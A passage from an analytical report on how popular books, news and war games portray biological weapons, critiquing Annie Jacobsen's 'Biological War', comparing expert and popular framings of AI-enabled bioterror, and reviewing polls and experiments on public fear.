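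Jacobsen can fairly reply that none of these cases involved a germ that spreads easily through the air. The flu strain that reappeared in 1977, after about 20 years, is a better precedent for her. It probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial and spread around the world, but it was mild for most people. When plague broke out in Madagascar, health workers traced thousands of contacts, gave them antibiotics and ended the outbreak in about four months.

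### Social collapse

Jacobsen relies on war games, and on the people who ran or took part in them, for her account of society's collapse. She told Bennett that the phrase "fear of infection" recurs throughout the Pentagon's games, that this fear always leads to anarchy and insurrection, and that the games "know that or assume that". The difference matters because if a game's designers write riots into the script, those riots are not evidence of how people would behave.

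Jacobsen's best new material concerns *devolution*, a largely classified plan to keep a small group of officials governing from bunkers after a catastrophe. Craig Fugate, who ran the federal emergency agency under President Obama and approved the current version, described parts of it to her. In *Could a Single Pathogen Bring Down Civilization?*, she presents rehearsals of the plan as proof of a gap between what officials prepare for and what the public understands. The rehearsals show that officials take the possibility seriously, but not that they expect it. Fugate himself called it "a maximum of maximum events".

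This part of the scenario has little historical support. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people within a few years, but most kingdoms survived. Some people stole and hoarded during COVID-19, but far more stayed at home and helped their neighbours. However, no modern city has faced a disease that kills most of its victims in days, and medieval villages did not depend on lorry drivers and power stations. If enough essential workers stayed away from work, food and water could run short well before the disease had infected most people. Any estimate of how quickly order would then fail, even a general's, is a guess.

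Jacobsen describes mass death and total breakdown, and writes that "everyone in the business of preventing biological warfare knows this to be true." But people in that field disagree even about whether a large attack is likely. She can reasonably say that the people she interviewed fear it.

### From a state laboratory to a basement

Jacobsen chose an accident after noticing that American planning documents refer to a "biological incident or attack". An accident needs no motive, and nobody can deny that accidents happen. She adds that about 3,500 laboratories in 110 countries can work with germs such as plague, and that the number of maximum-security laboratories in the United States has grown from two before September 2001 to 15 or more.

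Her interviews often turned to a different danger. She said on *Into the Impossible* that a kid in a basement with an AI system "could potentially" make this kind of weapon. She said to Bennett and Harbinger that officials had told her such a person *can* make a biological weapon. The Active Site trial of mid-2025 chatbots gives little support to either claim, though newer models may help beginners more.

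Editors also framed the book in terms of terrorism or attack. Semafor's *A ‘page-turning thriller’ of biological terror* (2026) called it a "bioterrorism sequel", although its central scenario has no terrorists. The Future of Life Institute's *First 24 Hours of a Bioweapon Attack*, a podcast with Jacobsen, has "attack" in its title but also discusses accidents.

The confusion matters because the remedies differ. A reader worried about Vector would want inspections, safer laboratories and an enforceable treaty. Screening DNA orders and restricting chatbots would do more against a lone attacker, but very little against a government laboratory that makes its own materials.

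Jacobsen also relies on a Pentagon chart that ranks biological weapons as the "greatest overall threat" among weapons of mass destruction. They ranked second to nuclear weapons for destructive power, but she says they ranked first overall because they are much easier to acquire. She describes the chart as part of an unclassified presentation. *The Spectator* presented the ranking as the view of "the US security state", a broad claim to base on one slide.

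### Reviewers and specialists

Literary reviewers admired the book and mostly accepted its plausibility. In *The New York Times*, Dwight Garner wrote that it "moves like a meteor" and took the number of people willing to be named in it as a sign of their esteem for Jacobsen. Named sources make a book easier to check, but an official who explains an evacuation plan is not necessarily endorsing the plague scenario in chapter one. Leitenberg, for example, supplied some of her Soviet material but had spent years criticising exaggerated scenarios.

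According to *The Week*, Gideon Lewis-Kraus, writing in *The New Yorker*, found the empty America at the end of the book "strangely anticlimactic, almost consoling", and wondered whether Jacobsen had kept too close to historical precedent to imagine how bad things could get. He still thought the book should unsettle people who sneer at talk of human extinction.

Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, who once commanded the British Army's regiment for defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, defended the method. In *Apocalypse Now* (2026), he argues that the absolute worst case forces readers to ask whether their governments are prepared. If reality turns out less bad, he adds, people should feel "fortunate rather than feel reassured". That is sensible advice for somebody who writes emergency plans, but it cannot test whether a scenario is realistic, because no outcome would count against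 the book.

Few biosecurity specialists appear to have reviewed *Biological War* (Jacobsen, 2026). De Bretton-Gordon comes closest, though he is best known for his work on chemical weapons. The publisher's page quotes *The Economist* calling the book "plausible" and *The Sunday Times* calling it "all too credible". Such extracts leave out reservations. The page prints the warmest line from *The Spectator*, for example, but not its complaint that the thriller writing becomes "a little too breathless". One reader quoted there calls the book "fiction in form but grounded firmly in fact", which is a fair description of the history chapters but much too generous about the timetable.

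### The Downing Street briefing of 2020

*The Spectator*'s reviewer, James Phillips, had been an adviser in Downing Street during the pandemic. At his urging, Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, called a meeting of scientists, officials and national security figures in the summer of 2020. Cummings was worried that a small group, or even one person, could cheaply obtain or build an engineered pathogen. The experts told him that this was essentially science fiction, and one of them said, "You can't beat Darwin."

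Phillips answered that five years earlier he had seen much of what they called impossible being done in a laboratory, and that scientists openly published such work. He also cited the American funding pause of 2014. If his account is right, people the British government trusted on this subject were badly out of date.

This account is one man's recollection, six years later, of a private meeting. He does not name the briefers, and he had a stake in the argument. The experts may also have been defending two different claims, that scientists cannot give a virus dangerous new properties and that one person could not do it cheaply. The bird flu experiments of 2011 disprove the first claim. The second is much stronger, because the experiments do not show that one person could do it cheaply, and Phillips himself writes that building such a weapon still takes more skill and resources than a lone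 amateur has.

Still, "science fiction" was a poor answer to give a worried official, who needed to know what a good laboratory could already do, what an amateur could do, and how fast the gap was closing. People who dismiss the threat can leave this out, as alarmists do. Phillips says that he and his colleagues "tried and largely failed" to turn the experience of COVID-19 into serious protection against something worse, but he does not show that this briefing was the reason. Britain later revised its biological security strategy, with a headline budget of £1.5 billion a year, but he complains that the money covers everything from bee health to pandemics and that DNA screening remains voluntary.

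### What a worried author can print

Phillips also describes a dilemma for anyone who writes about this subject. A vague warning is easy to ignore, but the details that make a warning more convincing may be an information hazard, and even a book without technical instructions might give somebody the idea. He praises Jacobsen for leaving out worse possibilities that, according to her acknowledgements, she came across during her interviews.

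He suspects that specialists will object to the design of her germ, "for reasons best left unsaid", and suggests that she may have made it implausible on purpose. If so, the book is safer, but readers cannot tell a deliberate mistake from an ordinary one. Experts also have good reason not to discuss such errors in popular accounts publicly, even serious ones, because explaining why one design would fail could point towards one that would work.

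This does not excuse every omission. Authors can show the sensitive parts to several independent specialists and report whether they agreed, as *The New York Times* did with its chatbot transcripts. They can also give details that don't help an attacker, such as the number of hospital beds, the delay before a military unit is ready and the odds of an accident. Voters learn more from these details than from the design of a germ.

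### Nuclear War and the search for an effect

*Nuclear War* used the same approach, with a scenario that goes from a launch to nuclear winter in 72 minutes. Its British publisher says it has sold 200,000 copies. It also reached professional readers, since the CIA's journal published a three-page review of it. Liptak called *Nuclear War* "a scary, flawed warning", but was more favorable about *Biological War*.

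The nuclear scenario rests on better-established facts. Nobody disputes that the missiles exist and work, or roughly what a warhead does to a city, so the main uncertainties are why somebody would fire one and how others would respond. In *Biological War*, the weapon itself and its rate of spread are also uncertain.

As of early December 2026, there is no sign that *Biological War* has changed policy, and no American or British official appears to have cited it in a hearing, policy document or public statement. The timing rules out some possible links between the book and policy events. The United States announced its ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research on the day the book was published, and Anthony Fauci's Senate hearing took place the day after. The November DNA screening policy carried out an order from 2025.

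Commentators have compared later news to the book. In October 2026 a 28-year-old researcher, Darya Shipilova, died of an infection after working at a plague institute in Irkutsk, Siberia. Early reports attributed her death to pneumonic plague. Officials then ruled that out without naming another cause, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* (2026). Young's *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague* (2026) reported that Russia denied any accident and that the WHO wanted to know why officials had at first monitored nearly 200 of her contacts. Common Dreams' *Something Else to Worry About* (2026) found "frightening similarities" between the case and Jacobsen's story. The official secrecy was similar, but nothing made public suggests an engineered germ.

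Liptak hopes the book will reach the right people, as *The Cobra Event* reached President Clinton. Clinton asked Congress for money nearly eight months after that novel came out, and *Biological War* has been on sale for just over four months.

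## How popular accounts differ from expert assessments

Scholars of literature, science and the media have studied how people tell stories about disease and biological weapons. Most of their work predates the chatbot investigations and Annie Jacobsen's *Biological War*, but it helps explain why accounts written decades apart resemble one another.

### The outbreak narrative

In the mid-1990s Priscilla Wald, a professor of English at Duke University, noticed that books, films and scientific articles about new diseases followed much the same plot. In *Contagious*, Wald (2008) called this plot the *outbreak narrative*. Scientists identify a new infection, follow it as people carry it around the world, and contain it. The story includes stock figures such as the first patient and the "superspreader".

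Scientists supplied much of the popular outbreak narrative. In Wald and Weed's *COVID-19 and the Outbreak Narrative*, an interview from April 2020, Wald traces the narrative to a 1989 conference on emerging viruses at the National Institutes of Health. The participants wanted to warn that human activity was causing the problem, as people settled in new places, encountered unfamiliar microbes and then travelled. But nearly every article in the collections that followed also described a war against microbes that cross borders. Journalists and film-makers repeated the story of a war but left out most of the argument about development. In their version, doctors are the heroes for defeating the virus, and nobody has to change how they live.

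Wald's main complaint is that this plot leaves out poverty, which she considers the biggest single factor that turns an outbreak into a pandemic. Because the story begins with the outbreak, it also leaves out the commitment 134 countries made in 1978 to work for universal basic health care by 2000.

Her best example of the harm a story can do is the early history of AIDS, which doctors at first called "gay-related immune deficiency". She argues that the name kept investigators from asking why people with haemophilia were falling ill, and therefore from suspecting the blood supply. Her broader claim that such stories affect survival rates and economies is harder to establish by reading texts, because the disease itself affects both.

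*The Hot Zone* fits the plot closely. Schaffer (2008), in a review of Wald's book, places it among 1990s accounts in which disease comes from supposedly "primitive" places like Africa. *The Cobra Event* keeps the medical detective, but its disease comes from a deranged scientist instead of the African forest. Dark Winter and *Biological War* depart from the plot because nobody contains the disease in time. Wald worries that readers will trust medicine to save them, but these two accounts give them little reason to. Both still start with the emergency and include little about ordinary health care, an omission Wald objects to.

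### Technology alone, or people using it

In *Framing biosecurity*, Kathleen Vogel (2008), who studies how governments assess biological weapons, found a similar pattern in official thinking. In the dominant frame, which she calls the "biotech revolution" frame, technology drives the threat. On this view, more people can make weapons as tools improve and spread, so analysts concentrate on equipment, materials and the future. In her alternative, the "biosocial" frame, analysts start with the people who would use the tools and consider what skills they have, whom they work with and what kind of organisation they belong to.

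She applied it to several cases in her 2012 book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, according to New Books Network's summary. They included Stepnogorsk, the anthrax plant in Kazakhstan that Ken Alibek had managed, and the CIA's mistaken assessment of Iraq, where she studied the analysts as well as the weapons. Secrecy, the choice of experts and the style of reports written for the president all shaped the agency's conclusions.

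Popular accounts and expert assessments can interpret the same experiment differently. In 2002 a university team made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and mail-order DNA. Many commentators concluded that terrorists could now do the same by following the published methods. Vogel interviewed the scientists and learned that one of the hardest steps depended on craft skill, which readers could not have guessed from those methods.

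Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, extended this argument to a whole field. All three then worked at King's College London and had spent years at meetings on synthetic biology or biological weapons. They discussed a draft with 23 scientists, policy experts, journalists and social scientists. They identified five "myths", by which they meant misleading assumptions that may still contain some truth.

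- Synthetic biology is removing the need for skill, so terrorists will find it easier to exploit. Jefferson and colleagues reply that even professionals struggle with it. Aircraft makers use standard parts, but that does not enable a member of the public to build an airliner.
- Amateur biologists could provide terrorists with knowledge and tools. In fact the amateurs who do advanced work are mostly trained scientists, and beginners can need weeks to master a basic technique.
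- Cheap made-to-order DNA makes it easier to create biological weapons. The DNA is only an early stage of a long process.
- Scientists could design radically new pathogens. Soviet researchers found that strengthening one property of a microbe often weakened another.
- Terrorists want to cause mass casualties with biological weapons. The few confirmed attacks were small, and possessing a pathogen is a long way from having a weapon.

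Some of these replies are now out of date. DNA has become cheaper since 2014, when the price seemed to have stopped falling, and in 2025 researchers reported working viruses designed by AI, though these infect only bacteria. The reply about skill has held up better, since few of the beginners in the Active Site trial completed all the core tasks.

Jefferson and colleagues formed their ideas at meetings, many of them private, and then chose quotations to illustrate those ideas. The quotations show that influential people made these assumptions, but not how many people did.

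### Biological weapons in news about AI

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles that mentioned some harm from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) covered risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Human extinction or the collapse of civilisation appeared in 7.2%.

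The study has no separate category for biological weapons. It lists them as an example under "content safety", which also includes sexual images and hate speech. Content safety was covered in 8.3% of the articles. The best clue to biological weapons' share is a hand-sorted sample of 1,060 harms, of which only 12, about 1%, concerned violence and extremism, the group that includes all weapons.

An AI model sorted the rest with moderate accuracy. In a test, 58% of the harms it assigned to content safety belonged there, and it identified 70% of all the harms that did.

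*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. Malicious use of AI appeared in 31% of the American articles and 39% of the Australian ones, but that category ranges from disinformation to cyberattacks. The researchers mention "very few instances" of left-leaning American outlets reporting that AI might advise terrorists on biological weapons, and they give no total for the subject.

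Both samples exclude paywalled articles and end well before the newspaper investigations of 2026. Even so, biological weapons were probably a small part of AI news in 2023, when a Senate hearing and an executive order addressed them. A subject can evidently get attention in Washington without heavy press coverage. A few accounts may be enough if they reach the right people, as *The Cobra Event* reached President Clinton.

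### The cases compared

The table compares the main cases on the same features. "Success assumed" means the account takes for granted that an attacker would complete necessary steps, or that the failures required for an accident would occur.

| Case | Attacker or source | Success assumed? | Kind of evidence | Who vouches | Caveats given | Policy sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hot Zone*, 1994 | Natural virus | No, but the book dwells on what might have happened | Real outbreak in monkeys | Scientists who took part | Little about likelihood | None specific |
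| *The Cobra Event*, 1997 | Lone scientist | Yes | Fiction based on interviews | Experts whom Preston thanks | It is a novel, but a note calls the science real or possible | None explicit; several advisers wanted civilian biodefence |
| *Biohazard*, 1999 | Soviet state, then its former scientists' possible clients | Not for the Soviet arsenal; largely for terrorists | Memoir, partly confirmed | Alibek and officials who debriefed him | The danger from Russia had fallen | Stronger defences |
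| Dark Winter, 2001 | Terrorists, perhaps with a state's help | Yes | Scripted exercise | Former officials and academic experts | The million deaths depended on vaccination failing | More vaccine, better-prepared hospitals |
| Bird flu coverage, 2011–12 | Accident or misuse of published research | Often | Experiments on ferrets | The researchers and government advisers | Often missing at first | Limits on research and publication |
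| Laboratory-origin essays and books, 2021 | Laboratory accident | Does not apply, since the pandemic had happened | Circumstantial | Some prominent scientists | *Viral* claimed no proof; Wade argued for one side | Fuller investigation |
| AI demonstrations, 2022–23 | Mainly a non-expert with AI | Yes, for the laboratory work | Software output, a class exercise, pieces of DNA | The people who ran them | Present in the papers, rare in headlines | DNA screening, tests of AI models |
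| *New York Times* investigation, 2026 | Anyone with a chatbot, especially the trained | Partly | Transcripts and expert testing | Relman, Esvelt and seven outside experts | Catastrophe unlikely; sceptics quoted | None formally; criticises weak safeguards |
| Anthropic's five cases, 2026 | Working scientists, some at state institutions | No | Company records | Anthropic and an outside reviewer | No claim that anyone meant harm | Approved users only, longer data storage |
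| *Biological War*, 2026 | Accident at a state laboratory | Yes | Records and interviews, then invention | Named former officials | Sources given, but the invented parts sound equally certain | Mainly public awareness |

Most of the original accounts warn against reading too much into them, but the warnings tend to disappear when others retell the story. People who judge these accounts only by their headlines blame authors for some claims the authors did not make.

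### From possible to likely

Jefferson and colleagues think the main problem is that people describe speculation about the future as fact. Officials do this too. In 2011 the Chinese delegation told members of the Biological Weapons Convention that even some individuals could now make the Ebola and smallpox viruses. Nothing in the scientific literature of the time supported that claim about individuals. In interviews, Jacobsen has similarly described what an amateur with AI might do as something one can already do.

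Scientists can show that something is possible with a single success, but to show that it is likely, they need to know how often attempts fail and how many people try. That information is much harder to collect and makes a duller story. An expert who calls an attack possible might mean one chance in ten or one in a million, so a reporter learns very little from the statement.

Many accounts also rest on one vivid case. In 2006 a journalist from *The Guardian* ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a private address. Kevin Esvelt and Rocco Casagrande used a box of test tubes to make nearly the same point 17 years later. Both cases exposed a weakness in the checks on DNA orders, but they could not show how often the checks failed or what a criminal could have done next.

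A vivid case can also distort priorities. Danielle Ofri's review of *Contagious* contrasts the 2.5 million copies that *The Hot Zone* sold with the silence about ascaris, a parasitic worm that infects about 1.5 billion people. Ofri, a physician, is right that attention is uneven, but the number of infections is a poor measure of danger. Most people with the worm have mild symptoms or none, while Ebola later caused a deadly epidemic in West Africa.

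Popular accounts feature lone attackers less often than critics of the genre suggest. A lone attacker is central to *The Cobra Event* and much of the writing about chatbots, but the other cases mostly involve governments, organised groups or accidents. Lone attackers appear more often in interviews and headlines, where authors move from what a state did to what one person might do. Their evidence is weakest there, because a lone attacker lacks the staff and equipment that made the state programme dangerous.

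Specialists also worry about threats that involve no attacker. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (2026) reports how a panel of experts ranked hypothetical biological threats. The experts tended to be most concerned about naturally occurring pathogens, followed by the accidental release of natural pathogens and then their deliberate release.

Popular accounts often present an expert's fear as evidence, such as David Relman's shock at a chatbot's answer or Paul Keim's alarm about the altered bird flu virus. Such reactions deserve attention when the expert has seen something that others have not. But a microbiologist's fear is better evidence of how dangerous a microbe is than of what terrorists are likely to do, and most readers cannot tell which of these prompted the fear.

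Reporters can easily find an expert who expects a catastrophe, even if most experts do not. If one specialist in five expects one, a reporter who calls 15 specialists at random has a better than 96% chance of reaching at least one who does. The quotation would be genuine, but readers would need to know what the other 14 said to judge how common that view is.

### Experts as authors of alarm

In many of these cases, the alarm came from experts as well as popular writers. Joshua Lederberg reportedly suggested the engineered virus in Preston's novel, specialists wrote the Dark Winter script, and scientists ran the early AI demonstrations. Jefferson and colleagues found their five myths mainly in statements by scientists, security experts and officials. An FBI agent, for example, told a synthetic biology meeting in 2014 that the new technologies could "reduce our population by significant percentages".

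Official forecasts have failed too. In 2008 a commission advising the US government on weapons of mass destruction judged it more likely than not that terrorists would use one somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. No terrorist caused mass casualties with either by that date. One failed forecast does not prove that the commission's odds were unreasonable, but *Biohazard* and *The Cobra Event* were at least as cautious about timing as its report.

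Experts have also been too dismissive. Many doubted the scale of the Soviet programme, and in 2020 prominent virologists ruled out a laboratory accident too early. James Phillips recalls similar complacency among British government advisers that summer. Popular writers were closer to the truth than many specialists on at least the Soviet programme and the possibility of a laboratory accident.

Senator Lugar's survey showed that there is no single expert opinion to compare a book with. Checking whether an account deals with each step between an intention and an outbreak therefore reveals more than checking whether an expert wrote it. Casagrande's Senate statement, in which he acknowledged that nobody had yet properly compared chatbots with a library, did better by that test than many academic papers.

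### Who benefits from alarm or calm

Jefferson and colleagues argue that people in the security field often exaggerate the danger, deliberately or not, because alarm attracts money and attention to their work. Several cases fit this description. Alibek and his employers won federal grants and contracts. Two of the experts who briefed President Clinton in 1998 had business interests in products he might buy. Tara O'Toole, a main author of Dark Winter, later ran the science directorate of the Department of Homeland Security, although the government may have appointed her because her warnings were sound.

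Enthusiasm for a technology can also increase fear of it. The founders of synthetic biology attracted support by promising that it would make living things easy for anyone to engineer. If that were true, terrorists could engineer them too. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014) reports that leading synthetic biologists advocated this loss of skill barriers, while security officials feared it. AI companies are now in much the same position, because a chatbot that can teach anybody laboratory science is an attractive product but also a frightening one.

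Publishers and newspapers profit from frightening stories. The film *Outbreak* grossed $200 million, and Jacobsen's two scenarios were bestsellers. *The New York Times* also disclosed in its chatbot investigation that it was suing OpenAI.

People who play down a danger can have a stake in the debate too. Ron Fouchier was defending his own laboratory when he called the risk of a pandemic negligible. Peter Daszak, who organised the *Lancet* statement against "conspiracy theories", ran a group that had funded the Wuhan institute. Jefferson and colleagues admit that social scientists like themselves stress the complexity of laboratory life partly to show that people need social scientists. Their research centre was a partnership with synthetic biologists, who had reason to welcome a paper that called fears about their field exaggerated.

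A source's stake in a claim is a reason to check it. Alibek's account of a factory was easier to check than his forecasts. Confidential tests of chatbots are between these in difficulty, because outsiders could in principle repeat them but usually do not know exactly what the testers asked.

### The case for writing about the worst

Frightening scenarios have a serious defence, which begins with arithmetic. Suppose that small biological attacks happen once every ten years and kill five people each time, while a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year.

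small attacks: 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 expected deaths a year

catastrophe: 0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year

An assessment based only on past attacks would then miss more than 99.9% of the expected harm, so on this view Preston and Jacobsen are right to describe disasters that have never happened.

The calculation depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of the catastrophe were one in 100 million a year, its expected toll would fall to 0.1 deaths a year, less than that of the small attacks. A scenario includes the 10 million deaths but not their probability. The defence is therefore a good reason to investigate extreme risks, but not to believe that any particular one is large.

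Planners also need concrete pictures. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 blamed them partly on a failure of imagination. In Dark Winter, the players discovered that federal and state officials disagreed about who was in charge, which they would have been unlikely to learn from a table of probabilities. Despite their criticism, Jefferson and colleagues accept that imagining possible but improbable developments can help governments think about long-term security, but they object when people mistake the exercise for a description of the present.

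The main reply is that attention and money are limited. Jefferson and colleagues cite an estimate that the US government spent more than $70 billion on civilian biodefence in the years after 2001. Yet in 2011 the former senators who had led the weapons commission said the country was still unprepared for a large biological attack. They took this as a reason to do more, but it could equally mean that fear helps people raise money more than it helps them decide how to spend it.

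Some of that money may have displaced other research. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cites a 2005 study by the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons. The group found that US funding for research on bacteria of security concern, such as anthrax and plague, rose about 25-fold between 1999 and 2004, while funding for research on HIV and tuberculosis fell 20%. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the overall federal AIDS research budget, which grew in those years. Even if both figures are right for the grants the group counted, they do not prove that one change caused the other.

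The *Bulletin* article recommends spending more on prevention and basic health care, which would limit an outbreak whether it was natural, accidental or deliberate. This is close to what Wald wants, and nobody has to settle how likely an attack is before starting. A government that fears a particular disease may still have to prepare for it years in advance, for example by making smallpox vaccine.

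Jefferson and colleagues expect most real attacks to be crude and to cause far fewer casualties than those in popular scenarios. Worst-case scenarios would mislead planners less if planners also used milder ones. A health department could rehearse a smallpox epidemic one year and an outbreak of food poisoning, like Oregon's in 1984, the next.

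## What surveys and experiments show about effects on the public

A popular account can change policy through public opinion only if people fear biological attacks, the account contributes to that fear, and the fear changes what they want from their government. Critics and defenders of frightening scenarios both tend to assume that the scenarios frighten people. Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI but have seldom mentioned biological weapons, and ordinary polls cannot show what caused a fear.

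### Polls on AI and biological weapons

Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) contains the closest thing to a direct question. A polling firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online for Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, from 6 to 11 September 2025. The pollsters asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, giving the examples of "developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Of the respondents, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

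People who worried only about blackmail would have said yes, and so would people who thought an AI-made weapon barely possible, because the question was about what *could* happen. The 63% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of people who fear a biological attack than to an estimate of it.

People give very different answers when they have to name a danger themselves. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults by the Pew Research Center. Pew takes no policy positions and recruits people through random sampling of home addresses. In the survey, 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew asked about half of this group, 1,515 people, for their main reason. The most common answer, from 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Another 18% mentioned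 false or unreliable information, and 17% the difficulty of controlling AI.

Pew Research Center's *W173 Science Topline* (2025) lists every category researchers used to sort the answers, and none is for weapons. Biological weapons would fit best with the 11% of answers about people using AI for "bad purposes, such as scams and hacking", or the 6% classed as "other". If everyone in both groups had meant biological weapons, they would make up about 10% of all adults, but the true figure is probably far lower.

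A question that names a danger measures whether people find it believable, while an open question measures what is already on their minds. The same gap appears for the fear that AI will escape control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Only 9% of the people Pew asked for a reason had mentioned AI taking over.

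*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 study of 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking. The researchers searched the internet for common worries about AI and chose 16. Their list included armed drones and the possible suffering of AI systems, but not biological weapons.

Many people seem to associate AI and biology with medicine. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%. The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to take AI's risks more seriously, surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). According to *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, respondents expected AI to do the most good in "biosecurity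 and pandemic prevention". The post suggests that they were thinking of help with the next COVID-19 rather than of engineered pathogens.

Other polls are about attacks in general. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Gallup ran that poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. Respondents could have been thinking of hacking or drones. The Daily Signal describes a poll of 800 registered voters in which bioterrorism worried people more than Russia or China did. A group that campaigns for better protection of rural areas and small cities sponsored that poll, which did not cover AI.

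### Before and after the newspaper investigations

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. The *New York Times* investigation of 29 April happened to appear between the two rounds, so comparing the same people's answers before and after it is one way to look for an effect of the coverage.

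| | February–March | June–July | Change in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 42% | 39% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

The jump in opposition to data centres shows that the survey could detect a real change of opinion, yet general views of AI barely moved. The survey included no questions about weapons, however, so fear of a biological attack could have grown without affecting these answers. Many respondents had also probably never heard of the article.

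Polls over a longer period in 2026 also show little change. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of respondents to Quinnipiac's March poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, Jacobsen's book and Anthropic's disclosure, the figure was 53%.

According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. Pew began its 2023 survey six days after Dario Amodei warned the Senate about biological weapons, but the timing is weak evidence that his testimony caused the increase, because ChatGPT had become famous in the same months and people were arguing about jobs, cheating and human extinction.

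### Experiments on fear and anger

Researchers can separate a story's effects from other causes by randomly assigning people to different stories, but few do. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys and about 12% on survey experiments.

The experiment closest to the subject of biological attack took place in November 2001, in the autumn of the anthrax letters. For *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003), Jennifer Lerner and colleagues studied 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. They asked some participants to write about what made them afraid after the September attacks, then gave them a real news report about the anthrax threat. Others wrote about what made them angry and got a report about people abroad celebrating the attacks.

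Participants in the fear group then judged future terrorism more likely and planned more precautions than those in the anger group. The differences were modest. The researchers had also measured emotions in September, and people who were more anxious then still saw greater risks about two months later.

On average, participants estimated their chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year at about 20%. At that rate, terrorists would have hurt more than 50 million Americans. Weeks of real events and coverage had already made people so afraid that a few minutes of news in an experiment could add little.

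Lerner's results also suggest that a frightening story does not always make people feel less safe. A story with a villain may make readers angry, and anger lowered participants' estimates of risk. An account of a laboratory accident could therefore worry readers more than an account of an enemy attack with the same death toll, though Lerner and colleagues did not test this.

### Experiments on science fiction

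In a 2018 study, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction itself affects opinion about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. As they explain on the website Good Authority, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about these weapons and about the popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered the questions about films first, so that fictional killer robots would be fresh in their minds. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people object to them more.

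Neither the order of the questions nor the label had a significant effect on the public as a whole, though either may still have had a small effect. With two groups of 500 and evenly divided opinions, a difference of up to about six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. This alone is little evidence that the films caused their opposition, because they had chosen to watch them and may have differed from other people to begin with. But their opposition was stronger still if they had been randomly assigned to answer the film questions first. This is better evidence that fiction affects how its most devoted audience thinks about a real weapon. Readers of a novel about an engineered pathogen may be a similar minority.

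In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes an experiment in which support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary. Practical arguments may therefore affect public support more than frightening names do.

Both studies used short questions and descriptions, which are a poor substitute for a book. The psychologist Markus Appel and colleagues showed participants a full-length film, and those whose film had a humanlike robot in a main role came away with a clearer idea of what such robots are than those who watched a different film. A novel or memoir could likewise give readers a clearer idea of engineered pathogens, and Ken Alibek's *Biohazard* probably gave many readers their first definite idea of a Soviet weapons laboratory. However, understanding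 a danger better doesn't necessarily make people fear it more.

### Stories of AI catastrophe

The largest of these experiments, Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), tested the effects of news stories on 10,800 people in three online studies in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

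The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. This is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up by one point. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, but the researchers could not rule out chance after correcting for the number of tests they had run.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether such stories distract people from present harms, as critics of AI companies often claim. They found no consistent evidence that they do. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference chance could easily explain. Respondents in every group thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

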